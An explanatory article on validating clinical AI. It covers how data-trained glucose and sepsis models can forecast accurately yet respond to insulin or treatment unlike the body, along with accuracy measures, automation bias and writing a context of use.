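# Clinical AI that responds unlike the human body: over-trust and validation

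## Clinical AI tools and the terms used to judge them

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns information about a patient, such as blood tests, vital signs, scans and notes, into a prediction, a recommendation or an action. Most of it uses machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to the records of past patients and hospitals apply that model to new patients. Validation tests whether the output is accurate and safe enough for its intended use. Part of validation is checking the model response, which is how a model's output changes when one input, such as a dose or a vital sign, changes. A model can match past records closely and still predict a reaction to a new dose that no human body would have.

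### Five kinds of tool

A risk score converts a patient's data into the probability of one event within a stated time. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, estimates how likely an adult is to have sepsis or develop it within 24 hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score uses up to 22 items from the electronic record, including blood levels of lactate and procalcitonin, according to *From sepsis biomarker discovery to regulated in vitro diagnostics*. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2024, the trade outlet MedTech Dive reported that it was the first such tool to pass the agency's review, although hospitals were already using others that had not passed.

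A forecaster predicts the course of a patient's health. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a forecaster that adapts the type of neural network behind chatbots to sequences of diagnoses. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it without changes on data from 1.9 million Danes. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can generate possible future health histories covering up to 20 years.

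A treatment recommender compares possible actions and proposes one. In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) examine OVISS, a 2025 model for patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low. OVISS proposes when to start vasopressin, a drug that narrows the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches past cases for the actions that earn the most reward over time. Their study covered more than 14,000 patients. Using past records, they estimated that the odds of death would have been 19 per cent lower had clinicians followed the model. They did not report using OVISS to treat patients.

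A closed-loop controller delivers the treatment itself. In an artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin, a sensor reads glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose and a pump delivers it, with nobody approving each dose. Developers therefore test these algorithms on simulated patients first. The FDA accepts one simulator, UVA/Padova, as a substitute for pre-clinical trials (*Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, 2024).

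A language model gives advice in prose, such as a draft reply to a patient's message for a clinician to check. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites evaluations in which 6 per cent of AI-generated replies contained invented content and 7.1 per cent of drafts posed a severe risk of harm. These rates are specific to the models tested and quickly go out of date. The errors remain hard to catch even as the rates change, because they are written as fluently as the correct text.

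### Models fitted to records and models built from equations

Any of these tools may contain a data-trained model, whose behaviour developers fit to patient records without writing in any equations for how the body works. A mechanistic model starts from such equations. For glucose, a much simplified one would be:

change in glucose per minute = glucose entering the blood − *k* × insulin action × glucose level

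The constant *k* is positive, so more insulin can only push the forecast down. The modeller sets that direction in advance and uses the data only to estimate the size of *k* for a given patient. In a data-trained model, nothing fixes the direction in advance. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021) report in *Breiman's two cultures* that their data-trained glucose models often forecast a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin. The errors appeared in counterfactual forecasts, which are for doses and meals other than those the patient really had. One cause is that people usually take insulin when they eat.

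The equation-based simulator that Miller and colleagues tried was too rigid for data from daily life, where insulin sensitivity varies over the day and people move about and make mistakes in their food diaries. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) describes the same trade-off across physiology between mechanistic equations, which are interpretable and stable but oversimplify, and purely data-driven models, which predict well from associations that may not be causal. A hybrid model combines mechanistic equations or constraints with parts learned from data. In the original glucose study, *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020), a hybrid model forecast glucose better than either pure type and gave plausible answers for altered doses, though every model forecast poorly at long horizons.

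### Four features of the body

The body holds many of its internal values within a narrow range, a process that physiologists call homeostasis. Its main instrument is negative feedback, in which a departure from the range sets off changes that oppose it. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, illustrates this with blood pressure, which is a product of three quantities:

blood pressure = stroke volume × heart rate × peripheral resistance

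Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart ejects per beat, and peripheral resistance is the resistance of the vessels to flow. When sensors in the large arteries detect a fall in pressure, nerves from the brainstem speed up the heart, strengthen its beat and narrow the vessels. If stroke volume drops by 20 per cent and resistance stays the same, a 25 per cent rise in heart rate restores the pressure, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

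A normal blood pressure reading can hide serious blood loss. *Developmentally regulated effects of severe hemorrhage on cardiovascular homeostasis* sets out the standard teaching on bleeding. With a loss of up to about 30 per cent of the blood, the heart speeds up and blood pressure usually stays within normal limits. Beyond that, this compensation starts to fail and pressure falls, sometimes steeply.

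This also means that vital signs move together. An invented patient whose blood pressure drops by a third while every other reading stays the same is an odd test case for a model, because few real patients look like that, though some do. *The non-haemorrhagic vagal response to trauma* reviews clinical studies that found heart rate and blood pressure less tightly linked than the textbook scheme suggests, and reports going back to the First World War describe severe bleeding without a fast pulse.

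Many clinical measurements are dangerous when either too low or too high. Thongprayoon, Cheungpasitporn and colleagues (2019), in *Admission Serum Potassium Levels in Hospitalized Patients and One-Year Mortality*, studied 73,983 adult inpatients at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Of those with potassium between 4.0 and 4.4 milliequivalents per litre on admission, 10.6 per cent died within a year, compared with 22.6 per cent of those at 2.9 or below and 25.8 per cent of those at 5.5 or above. Sicker patients are more likely to have abnormal potassium, and adjusting for age, kidney function, other illnesses and other factors narrowed the gap. Even so, the hazard of death at both extremes remained more than 1.6 times that of the 4.0 to 4.4 group. A model that assumes a linear relationship between potassium and risk must therefore misestimate the risk for at least one extreme.

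Treatments also take time to act. Insulin keeps lowering glucose well after it enters the body, so two people with the same current reading may have glucose levels moving in different directions if one took a dose half an hour ago. A model given only current values cannot distinguish between the two. Murray and colleagues raise this objection to OVISS, which summarises a patient in 14 current measurements and leaves out recent trends and earlier treatment decisions.

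### Familiar and unfamiliar patients

Suppose developers train a sepsis score on patients aged 40 to 80 at one city hospital. For a 60-year-old from the same hospital, the model interpolates, which means it estimates between similar cases in its training data. For a 25-year-old, it extrapolates, extending a learned pattern to an age for which it had no cases. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) examined several social applications of AI and found that models extrapolate often and without notice. Checking each variable against its own range will not catch every instance of extrapolation. If all the slow heart rates in the training data came from 80-year-olds on heart drugs, a fit 45-year-old with a slow pulse is within range on both age and pulse but unlike anyone in the records.

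Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or conditions a model was trained on and those it is used on. It can occur without extrapolation. If the same score is used at a rural hospital where most patients are over 70 and fewer have sepsis, each patient may resemble someone in the training data even though the mix of patients has changed. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* documents a real case from 2022. In the training data, 48.4 per cent of the X-rays were abnormal, compared with 27.9 per cent at the Vietnamese hospital that used the tool. The tool's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. The scanners and the range of diseases may also have differed, and the hospital's radiologists had clinical information that the tool lacked, so no single cause of the fall has been established.

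### Measures of accuracy

The table shows ten invented patients, each with a risk from a sepsis score. The software raises an alarm when the risk is 60 per cent or more.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Alarm | Developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | no |
| C | 70% | yes | yes |
| D | 60% | yes | no |
| E | 50% | no | no |
| F | 40% | no | yes |
| G | 30% | no | no |
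| H | 30% | no | no |
| I | 20% | no | no |
| J | 10% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alarm detects. Three patients developed sepsis and the alarm detected two of them, A and C, so sensitivity is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Two of the four alarms were correct, so the positive predictive value is 50 per cent.

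Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Pairing each patient who developed sepsis with each who did not gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The septic patient has the higher predicted risk in 17 of them: seven for A, six for C and four for F. This fraction, 17/21 or 0.81, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures discrimination. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

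Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 4.8 expected cases, but only three occurred, so this score overestimates risk. Ten patients are far too few to judge calibration reliably, and a proper check also compares risks with frequencies separately among low-risk and high-risk patients. Halving every risk would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. But the highest risk would then be 45 per cent, so no alarm would sound and sensitivity would be zero. A good AUROC therefore does not show that a score is well calibrated, yet researchers often report AUROC without calibration. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviews three studies of in-hospital death among children, none of which reported calibration.

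Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same alarm were used on a ward where 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it might still catch two thirds of them and sound for two in seven of the others. It would then give 20 true alarms and about 277 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop from 50 to about 7 per cent. The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, so some of the X-ray tool's decline may simply reflect a smaller share of abnormal films.

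These measures compare a model's output with what happened to patients under the treatment they received. None of them involves changing an input, so a model with an AUROC of 0.95 may still be wrong about what a larger dose would do.

### Trust and reliance

A tool's effect on patients also depends on the people who use it. In 2004, psychologists John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following advice. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observation. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their initial answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A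 doctor who plans 10 units of insulin, sees a recommendation of 20 and gives 15 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Reliance depends on workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task as well as on trust. In one experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

High trust and frequent reliance are not good in themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the table, a doctor who treats patient B for sepsis because of the alarm over-relies, and one who dismisses the alarm for patient A under-relies. A doctor who acts on every alarm will seem to do well with an accurate tool, but she has no protection when the tool is wrong.

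Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, and it leads to over-reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. Failing to act on Patient F, who developed sepsis without an alarm, would be an error of omission. The concern predates modern AI. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997.

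Both errors occur in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. In other studies it reviewed, clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt the tool. It is less clear how far findings from other fields apply to clinicians, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis analysed used novices.

Patients are typically harmed only when a model responds wrongly and a person acts on that response. If a model's forecasts show glucose rising after insulin, a tool built on it could recommend insulin for a patient whose glucose is already too low. A nurse who recognises the mistake will withhold the dose, preventing the harm, but one who over-relies on the tool will give it. Nobody reviews the individual doses given by a closed-loop controller, so people rely on it earlier, when they decide to switch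 it on and leave it running.

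## Why a model can predict well and still respond unlike the body

Developers usually fit a data-trained model by minimizing its average error on past records. Those records contain no outcomes for doses that nobody gave, so a model can reach a low error even if its predictions respond wrongly to insulin or don't respond at all.

Much of the evidence comes from glucose forecasting, where records are dense and researchers agree that insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrate raises it. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the individual records of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. They compared the networks with a rule that repeats the last glucose reading and so cannot respond to insulin. For forecasts two hours ahead, the rule had a root-mean-square error (a typical error that counts large misses more heavily) of 58.9 milligrams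 per decilitre (mg/dL) in a Manchester group and 58.4 in an Ohio group. The best network had larger errors, at 64.2 and 67.9.

The networks were at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained them to forecast five minutes ahead, then fed their forecasts back in to reach two hours. Retraining the best network for longer horizons cut its errors to 60.1 and 63.5, but it still did not beat the rule. Designs that forecast two hours in a single step might do better.

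### Inputs that always move together

People with type 1 diabetes usually match their mealtime insulin to the carbohydrate in the meal. Statisticians call this close link between inputs collinearity. Suppose a patient's glucose rises by 4 mg/dL for each gram of carbohydrate and falls by 40 for each unit of insulin, and she always takes 0.08 units per gram. A meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate raises her glucose by 200, and the 4 units she takes with it lower it by 160, so it ends up 40 higher.

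A false model that ignores food and adds 10 mg/dL per unit of insulin also predicts a rise of 40 mg/dL. It fits every other meal too, because each gram brings a net rise of 4 − 40 × 0.08 = 0.8 mg/dL, and the false model predicts the same rise, 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 mg/dL.

One day she takes 2 units of insulin without food to correct a high reading. The false model predicts that her glucose will rise by 20, but it falls by 80.

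Many other models fit her meals just as well. If *a* is the effect of a gram of carbohydrate and *b* the effect of a unit of insulin, a model fits every meal exactly whenever

*a* + 0.08 × *b* = 0.8

The table gives four of the possible pairs.

| Model | Effect per gram | Effect per unit | 50 g with 4 units | 2 units without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body | +4 | −40 | +40 | −80 |
| Insulin too weak | +2 | −15 | +40 | −30 |
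| Insulin has no effect | +0.8 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| Insulin reversed | 0 | +10 | +40 | +20 |

A single correction dose without food would distinguish between these models, which even a thousand more meals at the same ratio would not do. Real records contain such doses, but less often than meals, and exercise, stress and miscounted food make their effect harder to isolate.

Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, studied the problem on ten virtual adults in an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, where they knew the true answer. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences, on days when the virtual adults dosed insulin by the usual mealtime formula. They compared it with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin-delivery system that calculates the effects of food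 and insulin separately. On new days under the same formula, the LSTM was far more accurate, with a 30-minute forecast error of 11.57 mg/dL against 18.46 mg/dL for Loop.

Lee and colleagues then used each forecaster to choose doses. After every meal, a program drew 50 random doses and gave the one with the lowest forecast risk. The virtual adults spent 77.14 per cent of their time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL with the LSTM and 86.20 per cent with Loop. They also had more low glucose with the LSTM. The LSTM did worse mostly because it forecast poorly for unfamiliar combinations of food and insulin. Four hours ahead, its error was 22.73 mg/dL for combinations that occurred under the mealtime formula and 62.83 mg/dL for the rest, while Loop's was about 50 mg/dL for both. Lee and colleagues expect that a network that had captured the effects of food and insulin separately would do better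 than Loop.

### The same error in a real patient's records

A 2023 experiment produced a real version of the false model. The researchers chose one woman from OhioT1DM, a dataset on 12 people with type 1 diabetes, because she had the most complete records of meals and insulin. They trained two LSTMs of the same size on six weeks of her data and tested them on the last ten days. One network received the raw doses and meals. The other received the output of fixed filters that turned each dose into an estimate of the insulin still active in the body, and each meal into an estimate of the carbohydrate not yet absorbed.

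The raw-input network had an error of 21.43 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33.16 mg/dL at 60 minutes, compared with 21.67 and 33.45 for the filtered network. The differences were small, but anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the raw-input network.

To find out how each input affected the forecasts, the researchers used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players, with the inputs as players and the forecast as the winnings. SHAP calculates how much the forecast changes when one input joins each possible group of the others, and takes a weighted average of those changes. For a simple linear model the result reduces to

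contribution of insulin = effect per unit × (dose − average dose)

Suppose the invented patient's average dose is 4 units. A dose of 6 units then has a SHAP value of −40 × 2 = −80 mg/dL in the true model and +10 × 2 = +20 mg/dL in the false one. These values have opposite signs even though the two models make identical errors on her meals.

In the real experiment, high insulin raised the raw-input network's forecasts at both horizons. In the filtered network, insulin mostly lowered the forecast and carbohydrate raised it.

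The researchers next connected each network to a simple dosing rule. From two hours after a meal, whenever glucose was above 180 mg/dL, the rule tried a range of doses and chose the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (forecast glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

The first term penalises distance from a target of 120 and the second penalises large doses. If a network predicts that insulin raises glucose, any dose increases both terms when the forecast is already high, so the total penalty is lowest at a dose of zero. The raw-input network never led to a correction, and simulated time in range stayed at 60.9 per cent, the same as with no advice. With the filtered network, time in range rose to 80.7 per cent.

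Because the rule acted only above 180 mg/dL, the worst the raw-input network could do was leave high glucose untreated. Without that restriction, the same formula could be lethal. Given the invented false model and a forecast of 80 mg/dL, it would choose about 3.6 units of insulin to raise glucose towards 120 mg/dL. In the patient's body, that dose would lower glucose by about 145 mg/dL.

The experiment covers only one patient and five after-meal periods, which the researchers chose because she ate nothing more and took no corrections for eight hours. The dosing results come from a mechanistic model that they fitted to her data, so nobody observed how the corrections would have affected her.

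In *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023) found the same confusion in a larger dataset of 1.6 million five-minute samples, donated by 18 people who used do-it-yourself automated insulin systems. Their neural network's median error in forecasting the next reading was 1.9 mg/dL lower than a hybrid model's and 3.5 mg/dL lower than that of the Hovorka model, a widely used mechanistic simulator. Yet SHAP showed that insulin raised the network's glucose predictions overall in the four hours after a dose.

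The timing of the forecast effects suggests that the network attributed the rise in glucose after a meal to insulin and the later fall to food. Glucose typically follows this pattern because food acts faster than insulin. The network forecast a marked rise five minutes after insulin, much too soon for the drug to cause any change, and a fall 95 minutes after carbohydrate.

The correlation between insulin and carbohydrate in these records was only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so a model can confuse two inputs even when they are not strongly correlated. SHAP assumes that inputs vary independently, and Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may have affected their SHAP values.

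### Treatment that follows the illness

Automated pumps create a different problem because they deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, and high glucose is often still high an hour later. The records therefore show large doses followed by high readings, even though each dose left glucose lower than it would otherwise have been. This is confounding by treatment, in which the patient's condition affects both the dose and the outcome.

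With perfect collinearity, the records fit the true model and the false one equally well. With confounding, the false model can fit better if the inputs leave out some of what determined the dose. More records of the same kind will then make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured the effect in the UVA/Padova simulator, where a version of the commercial algorithm Control-IQ set the insulin. Higher background insulin correlated with higher glucose afterwards (+0.451). When they changed the background insulin themselves and kept the patient, the history and the later meals the same, the correlation was −0.931.

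Namazi and Shakeri trained forecasters only on the episodes that Control-IQ had managed, then had them forecast glucose under the changed insulin plans. For changes to background insulin, five neural networks and ARIMAX, a much simpler statistical model, got the direction of the four-hour effect right in 4.7 to 9.5 per cent of cases. For boluses, which are single larger doses, the same models were right in 47.8 to 85.7 per cent. Namazi and Shakeri point out that the misleading association was stronger for background insulin. Each extra unit went with a glucose rise of 65.5 mg/dL in the records but caused a fall of 11.5 when they intervened. For boluses, the figures were a rise of 7.5 and a fall of 3.3. The researchers consider confounding a likely explanation but do not claim to have shown that it is the only one.

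The best-known hospital example concerns pneumonia. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) use it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* to argue for models that people can read and correct. Researchers had trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was more accurate than a model made of simple rules, but the rules were easy to read. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

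The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern of lower risk among patients with asthma was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients at once, some to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and that aggressive treatment had brought their risk below that of other patients.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pneumonia kills 10 per cent of patients without asthma and 20 per cent of patients with asthma on an ordinary ward, and that intensive care cuts the death rate for those with asthma to 5 per cent. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 10 per cent for the rest. An accurate model will then predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, as if asthma were protective. A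 hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw intensive care from the people who need it most.

The team set the neural network aside and used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change that weight by hand. They could have tried to remove the asthma effect from the neural network too, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women receive more aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

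### Clinicians' actions as predictors

The asthma pattern arose because treatment changed the outcome. A model can also learn misleading patterns when its inputs include clinicians' actions. For example, a nurse who is worried by how a patient looks may ask for an unplanned lactate test, and the order appears in the record before the result. Staff tend to order such tests for patients who are getting worse, so the order predicts deterioration whatever the result.

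*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, a viewpoint article by Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays that shows how much information staff actions carry. Models given only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models that use the full record.

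A model that relies on staff activity raises its predicted risk when someone orders a test, even though the order does nothing to the body. If orders already account for most of the outcome, training may also give little weight to vital signs. A patient whose blood pressure is falling unnoticed could then keep a low risk score until someone reacts. Yang and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which neural networks favoured simple features, sometimes at the expense of complex ones that predicted better.

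Standard checks look for leakage, which is the use of information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. They do not catch a model's reliance on a lactate order, because staff had already placed the order when the model made its prediction. That reliance becomes a problem when a hospital buys the model to warn staff before they suspect anything. An early version of the Epic sepsis model did no better than chance once evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning, although an updated version still performed well in a similar check.

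Removing orders from the inputs only partly solves the problem. Worried staff also measure vital signs more often, so the number and timing of the readings still reflect their concern. The outcome label can also depend on clinical judgement. If developers date the start of sepsis from the first antibiotic, they partly train the model to predict when a doctor will prescribe one.

### Few records at the dangerous extremes

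Patients spend little time in the states where a wrong forecast would hurt them most. In the Manchester group that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, an average of 3.1 per cent of glucose readings were below 70 mg/dL. If a model's forecasts miss by 10 mg/dL on ordinary readings and by 30 on low ones, its average error is 0.969 × 10 + 0.031 × 30, or about 10.6 mg/dL. Forecasting the low readings perfectly would reduce that average by less than 1 mg/dL, so training to minimise average error only weakly favours a model that gets them right.

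Ibrahim and colleagues found larger errors at low and high glucose than in the target range, in both groups of patients. Emerson and colleagues trained their network with an error measure that adds a penalty for mistakes at dangerous glucose levels, but its errors still varied more during low glucose.

An average across low-glucose episodes can also hide poor performance on some of them. Namazi and Shakeri tested eight forecasters as low-glucose alarms on data from four clinical trials, with a target of two false alarms per patient per day. On average, the alarms gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5 per cent of the low episodes that began within half an hour after an insulin bolus, compared with 67.6 per cent of all other low episodes. A poor response to insulin in the forecasters would produce such a gap, but the trial data cannot show that this was the cause.

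The few extreme records mostly show patients being treated. A person whose glucose drops too low eats sugar, and a hospital patient whose blood pressure collapses receives fluids and drugs. The data therefore contain little about what happens without treatment, so a model has to extrapolate.

### Missing values filled with normal ones

Most models need a number for every input, so developers fill in missing values, often with zero or a typical value. Emerson and colleagues entered zero carbohydrate wherever their records showed none. Standard advice for low glucose is to eat 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate without insulin, and many people do not log it in their device. Their records then show low glucose rising with no carbohydrate eaten. A flexible model can fit this pattern by learning that low glucose rises on its own.

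Emerson and colleagues suspect that the neural network adapted to sugar missing from the records. The hybrid and mechanistic models, whose equations do not let glucose jump without a cause, made their largest errors during low glucose, and the neural network had its biggest advantage over them there. If so, part of its superior accuracy came from reproducing a fault in the data.

They tried two repairs. In one, they used the Hovorka model to find glucose rises that no recorded meal could explain and added presumed meals, which increased the average from 5.34 to 6.65 meals a day. The retrained network then correctly predicted that carbohydrate would raise glucose at one, two, three and four hours, but still predicted that insulin would raise it at four hours. In the other, they deleted days with unusual carbohydrate totals. The network then correctly predicted that insulin would lower glucose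 at all four times, but wrongly predicted that carbohydrate would lower it at three and four hours.

The number of missing meal records varies from person to person. One OhioT1DM participant announced only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. With so few meals recorded, a model may attribute the combined effect of food and insulin to insulin alone.

The same mistake can happen with hospital data. Suppose a hospital measures lactate only in patients the staff are worried about, and developers fill every gap with a normal value of 1. Many patients with a recorded 1 were then never tested because nobody thought they needed it, and most of them do well. The model will learn an unusually low risk at exactly 1. A patient with a measured lactate of 1 will get the same low score, even though their doctors were worried enough to order the test.

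### Many models that fit equally well

The four models in the table above all fit the invented patient's meals perfectly but differ on everything else. Researchers call this underspecification, which means that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models the developers get. The result depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

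Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found underspecification in medical imaging, medical genomics, clinical risk prediction and language processing, according to CLN Stat's *How Underspecification Undermines Artificial Intelligence*. The medical systems they examined included one for retinal photographs and one for skin photographs. In one comparison, they trained 50 models by the same process. All 50 performed about equally well on the training data, but their results diverged widely in stress tests, which use conditions that ordinary test data do not cover.

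Glucose models with similar accuracy can also respond differently to insulin and carbohydrate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two versions of an LSTM that differed only in whether training penalised forecasts that moved the wrong way when insulin or carbohydrate changed. In the Ohio group, the average error five minutes ahead was 8.50 mg/dL with the penalty and 8.70 without it. Yet each extra unit of insulin lowered the two-hour forecast by an average of 3.37 mg/dL with the penalty and raised it by 1.70 without it. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) compared two ways of training a hybrid glucose model. The more elaborate one did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and its forecasts responded less consistently to insulin and carbohydrate.

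Models trained without the penalty do not always get the direction of insulin's effect wrong. The simplest LSTMs that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also lacked the penalty, and their average response was in the wrong direction for only 3 of the 13 Manchester patients and 3 of the 12 Ohio patients. A buyer cannot tell from the type of network or its forecasting error which way a particular model will respond.

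Simpler models offer limited protection. He Sarina Yang, a laboratory-medicine researcher whom CLN Stat interviewed, expects methods such as random forests to suffer less from underspecification than large neural networks, which are sensitive to their random starting values. But ARIMAX, the simple model in Namazi and Shakeri's study, did worst on the direction of background insulin's effect. Limiting a model's complexity narrows the range of models that training can produce, but it does not help when the records themselves lead training to the wrong one.

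### When a wrong response does harm

A wrong response can be harmless if people use the model only to predict what will happen under the usual care. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often under the treatment they received, so correcting the asthma pattern in the model would make an insurer's estimates of deaths worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the uncorrected model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

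The insurer can use past records to estimate directly what happens to patients like these when hospitals treat them as usual. The doctor needs to know what will happen to this patient if she sends him home. Few patients like him went home, and those who did may have been less ill, so she can't estimate this from the records without further assumptions or an experiment.

A model can also become dangerous when care changes, even if nobody uses it to choose a treatment. If a shortage of beds forced the invented hospital to treat pneumonia patients with asthma on ordinary wards, their death rate would rise from 5 to 20 per cent, but the model would still predict 5. If another hospital began testing every patient's lactate on arrival, an order for the test would no longer show that a clinician was worried, and a model that relied on orders would predict a higher risk for everyone. A successful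 model can also change care itself, when staff start to treat patients according to its scores.

People can easily start using a predictive model to choose treatment. A person with diabetes who sees a forecast of high glucose on her phone may well take insulin because of it. If she enters a planned dose in the app to see a new forecast, she is using it to choose treatment, whatever its developers intended. *MetaboNet-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark that ranks glucose forecasters by accuracy, warns that such algorithms could cause great harm if people used them to decide on insulin doses, and states that it was not designed to evaluate safety.

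A model can correctly predict whether a dose change will raise or lower glucose and still be poor at choosing a dose. ARIMAX predicted the direction correctly for altered boluses in 85.7 per cent of Namazi and Shakeri's cases, the best result of any model they trained. But when they used its forecasts to pick a bolus from 14 options, the pick was the best one in 6.25 per cent of episodes, about as often as random picking would be. The highest rate for any trained model was 31.25 per cent. Always choosing one particular option would have been right in 47.5 per cent, although the researchers could identify that option only afterwards. They also caution that their four-hour window may favour large doses, because it leaves out any low glucose that comes later.

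## Decide what the model will be trusted to do

Validation starts with a written claim about what the model is for. A glucose forecaster may be accurate enough to warn of low glucose but far too inaccurate to choose an insulin dose, so testers cannot judge it until they know its intended use. Developers should write the claim before testing, because afterwards they can shape it around whatever the model happened to do well.

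### Forecasts, what-if predictions and recommendations

Take a woman with type 1 diabetes who is about to eat and would normally take 4 units of insulin. A forecast estimates her glucose in two hours if she does what she usually does. A what-if prediction estimates it for some other dose, such as 3 units or 5. A recommendation names the dose to take. If *H* is her record so far, *Y* her glucose in two hours and *d* the dose, then:

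forecast = average *Y* for people with record *H* under their usual treatment

what-if prediction = average *Y* if everyone with record *H* took dose *d*

recommendation = the *d* with the lowest expected harm

As in the pneumonia example, past records alone can support a forecast, but a what-if prediction also needs causal knowledge from experiments, physiology or defensible assumptions. A recommendation needs both that knowledge and a judgement of how bad each outcome would be. The invented figures below show why.

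| Dose | Chance of low glucose | Chance of high glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 2% | 40% |
| 4 units | 5% | 20% |
| 5 units | 12% | 10% |

If low glucose is no worse than high glucose, 5 units is the best choice, with a total of 12 + 10 = 22, compared with 25 for 4 units and 42 for 3. If low glucose is twice as bad, 4 units has the lowest total (2 × 5 + 20 = 30). If it is ten times as bad, 3 units has the lowest total (10 × 2 + 40 = 60). More patient data would make the percentages more precise but would not show what the weights should be. Anyone who claims that a model recommends doses should therefore state the weights and who chose them.

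### Writing the context of use

A context of use states who uses the model, on which patients, for which decision and with what other information. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a 2024 webinar, the FDA advises developers to define a question about the real world first. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The FDA's example for a metal implant is whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load. The context of use then describes the model's part in answering the question, including its main inputs, their sources, and what other evidence will be considered.

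"The model predicts low glucose in people with diabetes" is too vague to test. A usable version for an invented alarm might read:

*For adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin and wear a glucose sensor at home. The model uses the last four hours of readings, logged insulin and logged meals. It warns the wearer when it expects glucose below 70 mg/dL within 30 minutes. The wearer confirms with a finger-prick test before eating sugar. Not for children, pregnant women or anyone choosing an insulin dose.*

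Each phrase commits the developer to something. "Logged meals", for instance, means that the test group must include people who forget to log them.

The statement of what the model will be trusted to do also needs a largest tolerable error. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025), backed by 35 specialists, makes this part of the first step and requires the error to stay below the limit at every point tested. It also asks for reference measurements with errors no more than a tenth of the limit. A limit of 20 mg/dL would call for a reference accurate to 2 mg/dL. Wearable glucose sensors are not that accurate, so their records alone could not meet the standard.

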